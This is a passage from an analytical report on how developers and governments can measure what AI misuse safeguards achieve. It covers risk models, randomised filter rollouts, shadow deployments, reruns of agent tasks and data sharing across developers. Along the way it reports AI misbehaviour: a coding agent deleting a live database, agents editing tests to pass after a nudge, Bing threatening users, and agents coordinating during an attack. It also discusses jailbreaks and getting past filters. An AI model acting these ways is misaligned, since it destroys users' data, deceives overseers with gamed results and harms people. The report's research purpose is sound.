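A developer deciding whether to release a model may still want a single number. It can calculate one by building a mathematical model of how attacks happen and using experts' estimates where data is missing. The result can form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case. A developer can argue either that a model is too weak to help with an attack or that safeguards stop people from using the help it could give.

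*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through an argument about safeguards for a hypothetical developer. Experts first write a set of requests that a novice planning an attack would need to make. Testers then try to get answers to them, using any method a real attacker could use, and the developer records how long this takes. Because banning testers' accounts would interrupt the test, the developer only tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time needed to get a new account to their totals. A separate team finds out how long that takes.

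The next step converts this delay into harm. Expected harm in a year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where *a* is the number of people who attempt an attack, D is the damage a successful attack does, f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. The integral is the average chance of success. Safeguards change p(t). An attacker who needs r answers, and can use Q of them a day, takes r/Q days to work through them with an unprotected model. If getting past the safeguards takes another E(r) days, then

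p(r/Q + E(r)) with safeguards = p(r/Q) without them.

In other words, the attacker eventually gets the same help, but later, and may run out of patience first.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Measured by testers, then extrapolated |
| Extra time because of account bans | Partly measured; experts adjust for illegal methods that testers cannot use |
| Chance of success with the unprotected model | Judged by experts, using tests of the model |
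| Number of requests an attacker makes per day | Judged by experts, using tests of the model |
| Chance of success without the model | Judged by experts |
| Number of attempts per year | Judged by experts |
| Time people are willing to spend | Judged by experts |
| Damage per successful attack | Judged by experts |

Suppose, for example, that ten people a year attempt an attack and each spends 20 weeks on it. With the unprotected model, each person's chance of success rises by one percentage point a week, to 20 percent. Without the model, it reaches 4 percent. Testers find that the safeguards increase the time needed to get a week's worth of answers from one week to four. An attacker therefore gets only five weeks' worth of help in 20 weeks and has a 5 percent chance of success.

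| | Chance of success | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 20% | 2.0 |
| Protected model | 5% | 0.5 |
| No model | 4% | 0.4 |

Clymer and colleagues estimate how much risk the release adds by comparing the protected model with no model, which gives 0.1 extra successes a year. The effect of the safeguards is instead the difference between the unprotected and protected models, which is 1.5 successes averted.

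Suppose a rival already offers an equally capable model with no safeguards. Attackers then have a 20 percent chance of success whether or not the developer releases its own model. The release adds no risk, so the developer easily passes its own test, even though its safeguards prevent no harm.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false. For example, they assume that the number of attempts is fixed, so safeguards cannot deter anyone from trying, and that attackers make the same requests with or without safeguards. They suggest choosing assumptions that overstate the risk. This makes sense for a decision about release, but it can exaggerate what safeguards achieve. If experts put the number of attempts at 50 to be on the safe side when the true number is ten, the estimate of attacks averted by the safeguards will be 7.5 instead of 1.5.

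### Changing the inputs

Sensitivity analysis shows how much a result depends on uncertain inputs. *Economic Evaluation of Environmental Health Interventions to Support Decision Making* describes three versions. An analyst can change one or more inputs and see how much the result moves, look for the input value at which the decision would change, or give every input a range of likely values and report the resulting spread.

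In the example, the number of attacks averted is proportional to the number of attempts. If there could be anywhere from two to 50 attempts, the safeguards avert between 0.3 and 7.5 attacks a year, even if all the other inputs are right. The result also depends on the delay, because if attackers could buy a working way past the safeguards and so lost no time, the safeguards would avert no attacks.

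Suppose the developer will release the model only if it adds no more than 0.2 successes a year. With ten attempts a year, the model adds 0.1, so the developer can release it. The developer could not release it if there were more than 20 attempts a year, or if the extra delay were less than about two and a third weeks instead of three. The developer can check the delay by hiring more testers, but it has no comparable way to find out whether ten or 25 people a year attempt an attack.

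Giving every input a range of values does not solve this, because experts have to choose the ranges. The analysis also cannot test anything the formula leaves out. In the formula, attackers persist with the same model for longer, so varying the inputs cannot show what happens when they switch to another model halfway through.

Manski has criticised economists for similar calculations, arguing in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty* that they have obtained precise estimates by making untenably strong assumptions, which makes the estimates less credible. Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally more helpful than no model.

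The simulation by Clymer and colleagues is probably most helpful for noticing changes in risk. It may correctly show that risk is rising even if its estimate of the absolute level is badly wrong. They propose that testers keep attacking the safeguards after release, including with methods bought on the black market, so that the developer can see when the safeguards delay attackers less and respond. They also simulate a sudden discovery that makes the safeguards useless. With their example inputs, risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit because attacks take a long time to prepare, so a developer that responds within one month would be in time. That response time is less reassuring for attacks that take only a few days, which they leave as an open problem.

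### No proof of an effect and proof of no effect

Suppose one study estimates that a safeguard averts between −2 and 5 attacks a year, and another estimates that a different safeguard averts between −0.1 and 0.1. Neither study establishes that its safeguard works, so both could be reported as finding "no effect". But the second is good evidence that its safeguard makes little difference, whereas the first is consistent with a large benefit. Like the first result, the lack of significant changes after 17 events involving self-driving cars doesn't rule out a large effect.

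Manski describes how medical researchers often handle this kind of uncertainty by keeping the existing treatment unless a trial shows a statistically significant benefit from the new one. He objects that the usual error rates are arbitrary and that the method ignores how bad a wrong decision would be. The result also depends on which option counts as the existing one. After the same inconclusive study, a developer without a filter would not add one, while a developer that already had the filter would keep it.

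Manski prefers rules that compare the consequences of each possible mistake. If the safeguard averts between 0 and 4.8 attacks, and its drawbacks for legitimate users are as bad as one attack, its net benefit is between −1 and 3.8. A developer that cares only about the worst outcome of each choice would leave the safeguard out, since −1 is worse than 0. He favours minimising regret, which is the gap between the result of a choice and the best result that was available. The largest possible regret is 1 if the developer adds the safeguard and it averts no attacks, and 3.8 if the developer leaves it out and it would have averted 4.8. Under this rule the developer should add the safeguard, even without proof that it prevents any attacks.

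The rule still requires assumptions. If the developer relied only on its records and took seriously the possibility that the safeguard causes 43.2 attacks, the potential regret from adding the safeguard would be 44.2, and the developer should leave it out. The case for adding the safeguard therefore depends on whether it is credible that blocked attackers do no better elsewhere.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

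Governments face the same choice with higher stakes, and researchers disagree about how much evidence governments should require before regulating. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers, argued that "highly committal" policies should require strong evidence of the risks. Governor Gavin Newsom of California made a similar argument that year when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill.

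The best reason for a high standard of evidence is that regulation can do harm. A law might require a safeguard that drives attackers to a model more useful to them, or one that does little beyond scoring well on tests. Developers would then have to maintain it with money and staff that better measures need. Laws are also hard to repeal, and a government that acts on speculation may be less credible later, when it has better grounds for alarm.

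In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. They point out that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and past events are weak evidence about unprecedented ones. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown successfully nine times before it exploded. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research.

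That history is a good reason to be suspicious of companies that ask for more evidence, but they may still be right about a particular rule. The more serious problem with a high standard is that nobody could meet it for some harms. If a government will require a safeguard against catastrophic attacks only after someone has measured a fall in such attacks, it may have to wait for centuries, with no better evidence for waiting than for acting.

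Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. A ban on releasing certain models is substantive, while a duty to register them or report incidents is procedural. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to hurry with process regulation, because those rules produce the missing information. They list 15 process measures, including independent risk assessments, reports on how people use released models, and protection for whistleblowers.

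Critics may object that paperwork is a burden and that reporting duties could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues say that the largest developers have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. They add that if politicians go further because of the reports, evidence-based policy would be working as intended.

Most of this information would not identify the effect of a safeguard, because none of the 15 measures requires anyone to keep a comparison group. Incident reports and risk assessments could still narrow the bounds on that effect, for example by showing how quickly attackers get past safeguards, and they would make it harder for developers to hide failures.

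The two sides now agree on many measures. Supporters of evidence-based policy have since called for governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harm afterwards and protect outside researchers from legal action. These proposals overlap heavily with the list of 15. The two sides still disagree about how to handle substantive rules in the meantime, such as a requirement to filter requests about biological weapons.

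One proposal is for people who disagree about the risks to agree in advance on what evidence would trigger which rule. This could work if the trigger is something researchers can observe, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities or the time testers need to get past its safeguards. For example, a government could require a filter that delays skilled testers by a certain number of weeks, and check that developers comply, without knowing how many attacks the filter prevents. If the trigger were instead proof that filters reduce biological attacks, the agreed rule might never take effect.

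## What could developers learn by changing how they deploy and log?

Developers choose when a safeguard starts, which accounts get it and what their logs record, so they can create some of the missing comparisons without waiting for a law or a rival's cooperation. These comparisons are most useful for studying common, mild harms and the behaviour of AI agents, and least useful for studying rare attacks by people.

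### Delaying a safeguard at random

Suppose a developer has a new fraud filter for 920,000 accounts. It turns the filter on immediately for half of them, chosen at random, and a month later for the rest. During that month, the waiting accounts serve as a control group, which the developer would not have if it launched the filter everywhere at once.

If one account in 10,000 would commit a fraud that month without the filter, the waiting group commits about 46 frauds. A filter that halves fraud leaves 23 in the other group, just enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The trial therefore allows 23 frauds in the waiting group that the filter would have prevented. Testing a weaker filter allows more, because detecting a 20 percent reduction takes 350 frauds in the waiting group, 70 of which the filter would have prevented.

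Companies already run trials like this on AI products. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a trial in which Alibaba gave an AI customer-service system to 302 workers, chosen at random by employee ID, while 345 worked without it. After 17 days, everyone got it. The system was not a safeguard, but developers could roll out a filter on the same timetable. Published trials of safeguards are harder to find and can be uninformative. *SIRF* (2026) describes a model that screens for risky content and users in two online services. The paper withholds the volumes, thresholds and confidence intervals for compliance reasons, and it presents the production results as a sign that the system works, not as a measurement of its effect.

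A random delay is hard to justify for safeguards against grave harms. A developer that delayed protection against biological weapons for half its users would endanger the public and learn almost nothing, since this design would also need about 46 catastrophes in the waiting group.

Spillovers between accounts also distort the result. A fraudster with three accounts has an 87.5 percent chance that at least one is in the waiting group (1 − 0.5³). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of randomisation to how participants affect each other. The developer could assign all accounts that share a payment card to the same group. Fraudsters could still move to another company's model, so the trial identifies only the effect on fraud committed with the developer's own model in the first month.

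The developer could instead toss a coin each week to decide whether the filter is on for everyone. Fraudsters would have no unfiltered accounts to move to while it was on, and over enough weeks the developer could separate the filter's effect from the effects of other events. But fraudsters could wait for a week with the filter off, and a fraud that begins in one week may end in another.

#### Requests near the cut-off

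A developer can also learn from a filter that applies to every user. Many filters score each request and block those above a cut-off. Requests, unlike model releases, are numerous enough that the developer can compare what users do after a request scores just above the cut-off with what they do after one scores just below it. The difference is an estimate of the effect of being blocked.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) took this approach to online comments. Deleting a comment reduced how much first offenders commented over the next week, while hiding one had no clear effect. A simple before-and-after comparison would be less reliable. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) point out in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* that it mixes the effect of a removal with the effect of having just written a rule-breaking comment.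 When they separated the two on a Reddit forum, removal reduced immediate rule-breaking, but they found no evidence that it improved behaviour in other ways.

The developer has to log the score of every request, including the ones it allows. Even then, it learns only about requests near the cut-off, and the most dangerous ones may score far above it.

### Extra protection and silent filters

Developers can give everyone a safe minimum and randomise what they add to it, which avoids removing protection. *Are You Sure?* (2026) did this in a laboratory study of people using AI agents that an attacker had compromised. The researchers randomly assigned 303 participants to one of three guardrails, the weakest being a single warning at the start.

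A trial like this identifies the effect of the extra protection but not the effect of the minimum. If the minimum already stops most dangerous requests, the extra protection can prevent little more, so the trial has to be large to detect its effect. The extra protection may also inconvenience legitimate users. If it clearly prevents harm, the developer should stop the trial and give everyone the extra protection.

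Developers can run a filter silently, in what they call a shadow deployment, so that it records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports running a new Anthropic filter this way on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The filter flagged 0.05 percent of them. The paper compares this with 0.38 percent for an earlier generation, but its comparison of four systems gives 0.073 percent for that generation. The same comparison gives 0.036 and 0.038 percent for two intermediate versions, so the newest filter flagged more than either of those. The rates alone don't show whether the newest filter caught more attacks or flagged more harmless requests.

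A silent run measures how often a filter would intervene and, if somebody reads a sample of the flagged requests, how often it would be wrong. It doesn't measure harm averted, because nobody sees how users would have reacted to a refusal. It also requires the developer to answer requests that the new filter flags as dangerous, so for grave harms the old filter should keep blocking during the run.

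In *Safety Nudges* (2026), a browser extension checked chatbot responses for safety problems for a week without telling users, then showed them warnings in the second week. The first week provides a baseline, but participants also completed a survey about AI risks between the two weeks, which could have changed their behaviour by itself. Hiding the warnings from a random half of participants in the second week would have separated the effect of the warnings from that of the survey.

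Silent filtering can also make a randomised trial much more precise. Suppose two equal groups would each commit 1,000 frauds if nothing were blocked, 50 of them after a request that the filter flags. Blocking prevents 40 of those 50.

| | Silent filter | Active filter | Difference | Standard deviation of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All frauds | 1,000 | 960 | 40 | 44 |
| Frauds after a flagged request | 50 | 10 | 40 | 8 |

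Chance could easily hide a difference between the groups in total frauds, but not a difference in frauds that follow a flagged request. To measure the second difference, the developer has to link frauds to accounts and run the filter silently on the control group, flagging requests without blocking them.

### Separate launch dates

A developer could also introduce a safeguard and a new capability on different dates. In the earlier example, 2 percent of attempts to misuse the old model succeeded, and 4 percent succeeded with the new model and its safeguards. Suppose the developer had added the safeguards to the old model a month before releasing the new one and seen the rate fall to 1 percent. The developer would know that the safeguards halved successful misuse of the old model, and that the rate rose by three percentage points when the new model replaced it. It still wouldn't know that 10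 percent of attempts would have succeeded if the new model had no safeguards.

A developer could first release a new model to vetted organisations under its existing safeguards. If 40 organisations received the model in January, the developer could randomly choose which of them got a new filter in February and which in March, and start account monitoring on other dates. This would separate the effects of safeguards that developers usually launch together. Because the customers are vetted, the test would mainly measure how the safeguards affect legitimate work. It would also delay the general release, and some models may be too dangerous for even this limited access.

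No developer seems to have publicly reported staggering a launch for this purpose, and outsiders can't easily make the comparison later. When the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) tested ChatGPT, it found that the app was safer than the API, the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. But the app ran a different model from the one the centre tested through the API, so the centre couldn't tell whether the model or the app's extra protections made the difference. OpenAI could find out by testing the same model both ways.

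### Old versions and repeated tests

Keeping old models, filters and settings lets a developer separate the effects of its own updates from changes in what attackers do. Suppose a filter blocks 90 percent of dangerous requests in January, and an updated version blocks 88 percent in July. The developer then runs January's filter on July's requests, and it blocks only 60 percent. The requests had therefore become much harder to block, lowering the old filter's block rate by 30 points, while the updates raised the block rate on July's requests by 28 points.

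Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured such a decline using public data from February to December 2023. The data contained 3,900 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and 19,650 harmless requests. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, so a real filter that attackers can probe might decline faster. They would have preferred to use developers' own traffic, but privacy restrictions prevented this. A developer could run the test internally, though it would have to store sensitive conversations and protect its archived models from theft.

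Developers can't learn from the archive what attackers would have sent in July if January's filter had stayed in place, because attackers chose their July requests in response to the newer filter.

Developers can use automatic alarms to decide when to repeat the comparison. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proposes one that needs no human labelling. But an alarm may go off because ordinary users have changed what they ask. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) found that one type of alarm produced 5.4 times as many false alarms on varied traffic unless recalibrated.

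#### The same test every month

Clymer and colleagues propose that testers keep attacking a safeguard after release. This would show the safeguard's decline most clearly if the testers' effort stayed fixed. Each month, new testers of similar skill would get the same questions, hours and pay. Testing the original filter alongside the current one would show how much attackers' methods had improved and how much the updates had helped.

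Suppose testers need 50 hours on average to find a way past the filter at launch. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing if that average later falls to 25 hours, the developer needs about 1,150 hours of testing at launch and the same amount later, enough for 23 successes in the first round and 46 in the second.

Cunningham and colleagues' results show how easily changes in testing effort can make systems hard to compare. They counted attacks that got harmful answers to more than five of eight questions. Testers found 13 such attacks on the oldest system in 695,000 attempts and one on the newest in 198,000. At the oldest system's rate, they would have expected 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The newest filter is probably harder to beat, but the payments, the questions and the model behind the filter also changed between tests, so the counts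 don't show how much harder.

Monthly tests reduce the problem of adaptation, but like any test of a safeguard they leave open what real attackers do.

### Why agents can be rerun

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself using tools such as email or a database. A developer can rerun an agent's task from nearly the same point by restoring the files, instructions and conversation, then starting the same model with no memory of the first run. As in an ablation test, the developer can compare many runs with and without a safeguard to estimate how it changes the probability of harm. This requires an archived model and a good record of the task. People can't be reset in this way, so the developer has to simulate anyone involved, which makes the method better suited to studying an agent's own mistakes than a person's misuse of it.

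#### Randomised checks within a task

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, randomised checks during agents' tasks. Each time an agent proposed to use a tool, for instance to cancel a customer's order, a coin toss determined whether a stronger model reviewed the proposal or the agent went ahead. Ordinary records would mislead if reviewers mostly checked risky actions, another case of confounding by indication.

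If Y is the final result of the task, the effect of a check at step t, after a history of events h, is

b(h) = E[Yₜ(1) − Yₜ(0) | h].

It includes everything the check changes later in the task. To estimate it, Sawarni and colleagues average the following score over similar steps:

m₁ − m₀ + (A/e)(Y − m₁) − ((1 − A)/(1 − e))(Y − m₀).

Here A is 1 if the check took place and 0 otherwise, e is the probability of a check (one half), and m₁ and m₀ are predictions of Y with and without the check. Because the researchers set e themselves, poor predictions make the average noisier but don't bias it.

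A GPT-5 nano agent ran 2,280 times in a simulated shop. Reviews made success more likely when the agent proposed to cancel an order or change its items, but their effect was unclear when it proposed to change the payment. For a Claude Haiku 5.5 agent, reviewing requests for information made almost no difference on average, but it helped when the agent looked up account details.

Developers can also use the same data to predict the effect of a policy, such as reviewing every proposal of one type and no others. When the researchers tested nine policies directly, with 456 runs each, eight of the results fell within the ranges they had estimated from the randomised data. These estimates need stronger assumptions about how the effect of a check depends on earlier events.

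On a simulated phone, reviewing the use of time and calculation tools raised the agent's score by 1.8 points, with a 95 percent range of −0.2 to 3.8. Reviewing one tool in that group, which constructs timestamps, raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). The study covered 49 overlapping groups of actions without adjusting for the number of comparisons. With 95 percent ranges, we would expect two or three groups to show an effect by chance even if reviews did nothing.

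A third experiment randomised an attack instead of a safeguard. After a coding agent failed its tests, it received either a neutral note or one encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests. The second note increased violations by 9.4 percentage points (uncertainty range 2.9 to 15.9) when the agent had one attempt left, and by 3.3 points (0.6 to 6.1) after its first failure. The ranges overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. If the difference is real, a developer who can check only some attempts should concentrate on an agent's last ones.

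Sawarni and colleagues used fairly small models and established benchmarks, so more capable agents may respond differently. In the shop and phone experiments, they measured task success rather than harm. They also assumed that one run does not affect another, which would be false for agents that communicate. A developer could use the method on live agents for actions that are easy to reverse and make checks compulsory for the rest.

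#### Rebuilding real incidents

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, start from harm that agents have already caused. Their system, ROGUE-AI, uses AI agents to find public reports of incidents and rebuild them offline with invented data. It also builds a matched control, which keeps the task but removes the hazard that the report blames. The effect of hazard H on harm h is

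P(h | do(H)) − P(h | do(not H)),

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the hazard instead of merely observing it.

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work used the same database as the live website. In a reconstruction of the incident, running the software's tests wipes the live records, while in the control the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

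The team collected 253 incidents, corrected the details of 76 and built 108 replications of 96 of the incidents, at an average cost of $3.28. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 percent of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1 percent of control sessions, which lacked it. The control rate is low partly because the builders had to make controls in which even a reckless agent could do no harm. Every session behind the 18 to 33 percent contained a hazard, and nobody knows how many real tasks do, so that figure is not the rate of incidents in real use.

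ROGUE-AI's headline result, that it reproduced the harm in 89 percent of replications, needs similar care. In the main experiment, the five models reproduced the harm in 57 of the 108 replications. The total rose to 96, or 89 percent, after older or weaker models reproduced 23 more and the team got another 16 to work, mostly by allowing more steps or restoring missing details. A different AI model also rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the original versions, and the two versions agreed on whether the incident recurred in only six cases. Seven of the 108 replications had no control that passed the check for differing only in the hazard.

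The team also tested a safeguard in replications where a model usually caused harm, adding a warning that named the hazard and its consequence. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in one of 40 sessions, and the other models did so in at most 62 percent of sessions. With a neutral note of the same length, the five models caused harm in 83 to 98 percent of sessions, so extra text alone does not explain the improvement. However, the researchers knew the hazard when they wrote the warning, and a developer often would not.

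Other defences came from the incident reports or from the companies' own fixes. The team also tried variants designed to get around some of them. Adding up the results for the five models gives these totals:

| Defence | Sessions with harm | Sessions with harm in the adapted variant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 | 6 of 15 |
| Checks on tools, such as spending limits | 26 of 730 | 98 of 352 |
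| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |
| Asking a simulated user to confirm | 0 of 135 | not tested |

The team tested these defences on different incidents, so the table can't rank them, but it shows that checks on tools were much weaker once someone had designed a way around them. Confirmation prevented all the harm, but one OpenAI model completed only 7 of 27 tasks with it, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence. The simulated user also approved only actions that the task called for, whereas a busy person might approve everything.

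The hardest incident to rebuild was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents used a message board that one of them had opened. ROGUE-AI reproduced only the first step. It gave 70 agents a task, but half lacked a key they needed to finish it. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of those 35 agents posted requests for help. When the file listed a read-only service, no agent posted. The statistical test treated the agents as independent, although they could read each other's posts and one request may have prompted the next. A developer would have to rerun the whole group many times to measure a safeguard's effect on agents that communicate.

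## What would data shared across developers and countries add?

A developer can rerun its own agents and randomise its own filters, but it can't see what a banned user does on a rival's model, how many people run an open-weight model privately, or how much fraud there was before a model was released. Other companies and governments hold some of this information and could start collecting more.

### Matching banned accounts

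If developers knew how many of the people they block go on to use other models, they could narrow the bounds on the number of attacks averted. They could find out by comparing identifiers such as phone numbers and payment cards, but swapping customer lists would be a serious breach of privacy. Scrambling the phone numbers first would not help much, since anyone with the list could scramble every possible number the same way and look for matches.

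Cryptographers have a better method, called private set intersection. In a simple version, developer A turns each identifier x into a number h(x) and raises it to a secret power a. Developer B raises the results to its own secret power b, shuffles them and sends them back. B also sends its own identifiers y as h(y)^b, and A raises these to the power a. The arithmetic makes it infeasible to work out the secret powers, and whenever x = y,

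(h(x)^a)^b = (h(y)^b)^a.

A can therefore count the matches, but the shuffling prevents it from telling which of its users they are. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2026) presents a method for many organisations to find the internet addresses that appear in at least a chosen number of their records, while revealing nothing about the rest. Security teams need to see the matching addresses, but a count would be enough to measure switching.

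The number of matches would overstate switching, because many people use several chatbots anyway. Suppose A bans 1,000 accounts and another 1,000 narrowly escape a ban. In the month before, 200 people in each group also use B. In the month after, 290 of the banned people and 220 of the others do. Those are increases of 90 and 20, so the bans moved about 70 people to B. This is probably an underestimate, because it misses people who sign up with a new phone and card, and people who already used B and now use it more. It is most likely to miss the most determined attackers.

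Social media researchers already have roughly this kind of data. *The Big Ban Theory* (Cerulli, Cima and colleagues, 2026) presents records of 25 moderation decisions made between 2015 and 2023, covering 339,125 users of Reddit and a rival site, Voat. The records run from three months before each decision to three months after. Where Reddit closed a whole forum, the records include what the forum's users posted elsewhere.

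Reddit banned the political forum r/ChapoTrapHouse in June 2020. In the three months before the ban, its regular users posted about 866,000 messages there and 1,272,000 elsewhere on Reddit. In the three months after, they posted 1,280,000 elsewhere, so few of the lost messages seem to have moved to other parts of Reddit. But some people lose interest over any three months, so posting elsewhere might have fallen without the ban. If so, the steady number of posts elsewhere hides some displacement. The data also cover only Reddit, so they miss anyone who left for another site. An equivalent study of chatbot users would need records from several developers and a comparison group of similar users whom nobody had banned.

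Governments can force companies to share records and still not get the data needed to measure a safeguard's effects. The EU requires large platforms to report their moderation decisions to a public database, but Cerulli and colleagues point out that researchers can't use it to study the effects of those decisions because it leaves out what users did before and afterwards.

AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed voluntarily in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities (*FMF Information Sharing*). This should help them stop attacks, but it doesn't require anyone to count how many blocked users switch to another service. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) proposes a system that would let AI services share disguised "fingerprints" of prompt injections. These could reveal how fast an attack method spreads,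 but not whether the same person is using it across services.

The Frontier Model Forum could organise account matching, or a regulator could require it. Rival developers might use it to agree on which customers to exclude, and a mistaken match could then lock an innocent person out of every major chatbot. An independent body could prevent this by publishing only totals and never telling developers whose accounts matched. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) similarly argues for separating information-sharing from incident reporting, because a system that confuses the two may suit neither purpose.

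### Tracking open-weight models

People who switch to an open-weight model may have no account to match, but many leave traces when they download the model from a public site or use it through a cloud company that runs it. Download sites could publish weekly download totals for each model, and cloud companies could publish the number of requests.

Casper and colleagues report that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Suppose a closed developer tightens its filters, and weekly downloads of one such model rise from 10,000 to 13,000 while downloads of the unmodified version rise by 10 percent. The 2,000 downloads beyond that 10 percent growth would be a sign of displacement. They would not show how many people wanted to do harm, since most may have switched because the closed model refused harmless requests. Downloads are also a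 poor measure of use, because one copy can serve thousands of people or sit unused.

Shared data still wouldn't reveal who is running an open-weight model privately. In the example of the 100 attackers, suppose account matching finds the 16 who moved to model B, and cloud records reveal three of the eight who moved to the open-weight model. That leaves 29 of the 48 blocked people. Five of them are running the model privately and 24 have given up, but researchers can't tell the two groups apart. Tracking could also drive careful attackers from cloud services to private use, which would look like a fall in misuse.

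A developer could learn more by serving the model from its own computers for a few months before releasing it. Casper and colleagues recommend research on such staged releases, partly because the developer can watch for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. They also describe tracing the origins and uses of models after release as an unsolved technical problem.

Governments could require large cloud companies to report weekly usage totals for widely used open-weight models, and could pay universities to analyse them. These totals would reveal nothing about any individual user, which matters because many people choose open-weight models for privacy. Cloud companies might object that the totals would help competitors. Publishing them a few months late would reduce that advantage and still allow researchers to study displacement.

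### Publishing usage beside incidents

Usage totals would let analysts compare developers of different sizes. If developer A's agents cause 40 recorded incidents in 100 million tasks and developer B's cause 10 in five million, B has five times as many incidents per task. The totals would have to count only the relevant kind of use, such as tasks with internet access or edits to photographs of people.

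Without usage totals, researchers rely on proxies. When Abraham and colleagues estimated the use of deepfake programs from GitHub stars, they assumed that a star counts for half as much after two years. If a program kept the same users and they made just as many deepfakes, its estimated rate of harm would double in that time. Monthly totals would also help analysts account for delays in recording incidents. Self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to enter the AI Incident Database, so analysts need to compare each incident with usage in the month when it happened.

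People will draw conclusions about how common a harm is even from poor data. Abraham and colleagues recount how a blog post from the AI Incident Database described deepfake-enabled fraud as a default business model. Four days later, the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

Researchers can sometimes estimate the recording rate by comparing two lists, which they can't do from usage totals alone. Say the police know of 200 AI-assisted frauds, banks know of 300, and 60 are on both lists. The police therefore know of 20 percent of the banks' cases. If they also know of 20 percent of all cases, there were 1,000 frauds. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish and seeing how many they catch again. The estimate will be too low if some frauds, such as very large ones, are more likely to reach both lists.

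A legislature could add usage totals to the incident reports that some developers already have to file. California similarly makes competing self-driving companies report their mileage. If developers object that the totals would expose their market share, a regulator could round the figures before publishing them.

### Measuring harm before a release

Researchers can't collect a baseline after a model comes out, so somebody has to measure harm beforehand. A national statistical office could regularly ask people whether they had been victims of fraud or blackmail, using the same questions each time.

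The surveys might have to be very large. Suppose 2 percent of people are victims of online fraud each year. If a new model doubled that rate, surveys before and after its release would need about 1,100 people each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. If it raised the rate to 2.2 percent, each survey would need about 80,000 people. In a country with 50 million adults, that smaller increase would mean 100,000 more victims a year.

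A change after the release could still have another cause, so it would help if several countries ran the same survey and some of them got the model later than others. Like the studies of Italy's ban, this comparison would measure the combined effect of a model and its safeguards. But a long record of harm would help researchers study each later change, including new safeguards and withdrawals like Claude Fable 5's.

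Governments would probably have to pay for the survey, perhaps through a charge on developers. Developers may not want to reveal release dates in advance, but they wouldn't have to if the survey ran all year. Respondents could refuse to take part, and the statistical office would publish only totals.

### Decoys

Victims don't always know what happened to them, and some are too embarrassed to report it in a survey. Decoys avoid this problem, as they did in the research on denial-of-service attacks. Researchers could set up thousands of fake company servers with known flaws to measure hacking. They could also measure fraud by creating email addresses and phone numbers that belong to nobody and counting the scams that arrive.

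Decoys would also record attacks by people who had switched models, even to an open-weight model running privately. But researchers would often not know whether an attacker had used AI. To help detect AI agents, researchers could hide an instruction in a decoy's files that a person would ignore and an agent might follow, though a well-designed agent might ignore it too.

Attackers may also learn to recognise decoys. Suppose 1,000 decoys record 500 attacks a month at first and 250 a year later. Either attacks have halved or attackers are avoiding the decoys. Researchers could test this by adding 100 decoys with a new design. If these record 50 attacks a month, the same rate per decoy as the originals at first, attackers have probably just learned to avoid the old ones.

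Decoys work best on attackers who try many targets and don't care which one they hit. Someone who wants to shut down a particular hospital won't attack a fake company. An attacker could also take over a decoy and use it against someone else, or store stolen personal data on it, so researchers would have to restrict its outgoing connections and delete such data quickly. Universities and government cybersecurity agencies could run decoys without asking AI developers for anything, which makes them easier to start than most other kinds of data sharing.

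### Agreeing on dates

Developers could also agree to take turns introducing the same safeguard. Suppose people use each of three chatbots, A, B and C, for 100 frauds a month. A new filter stops 40 of every 100. Half of the people it stops give up, and the other half use any model that will still help them.

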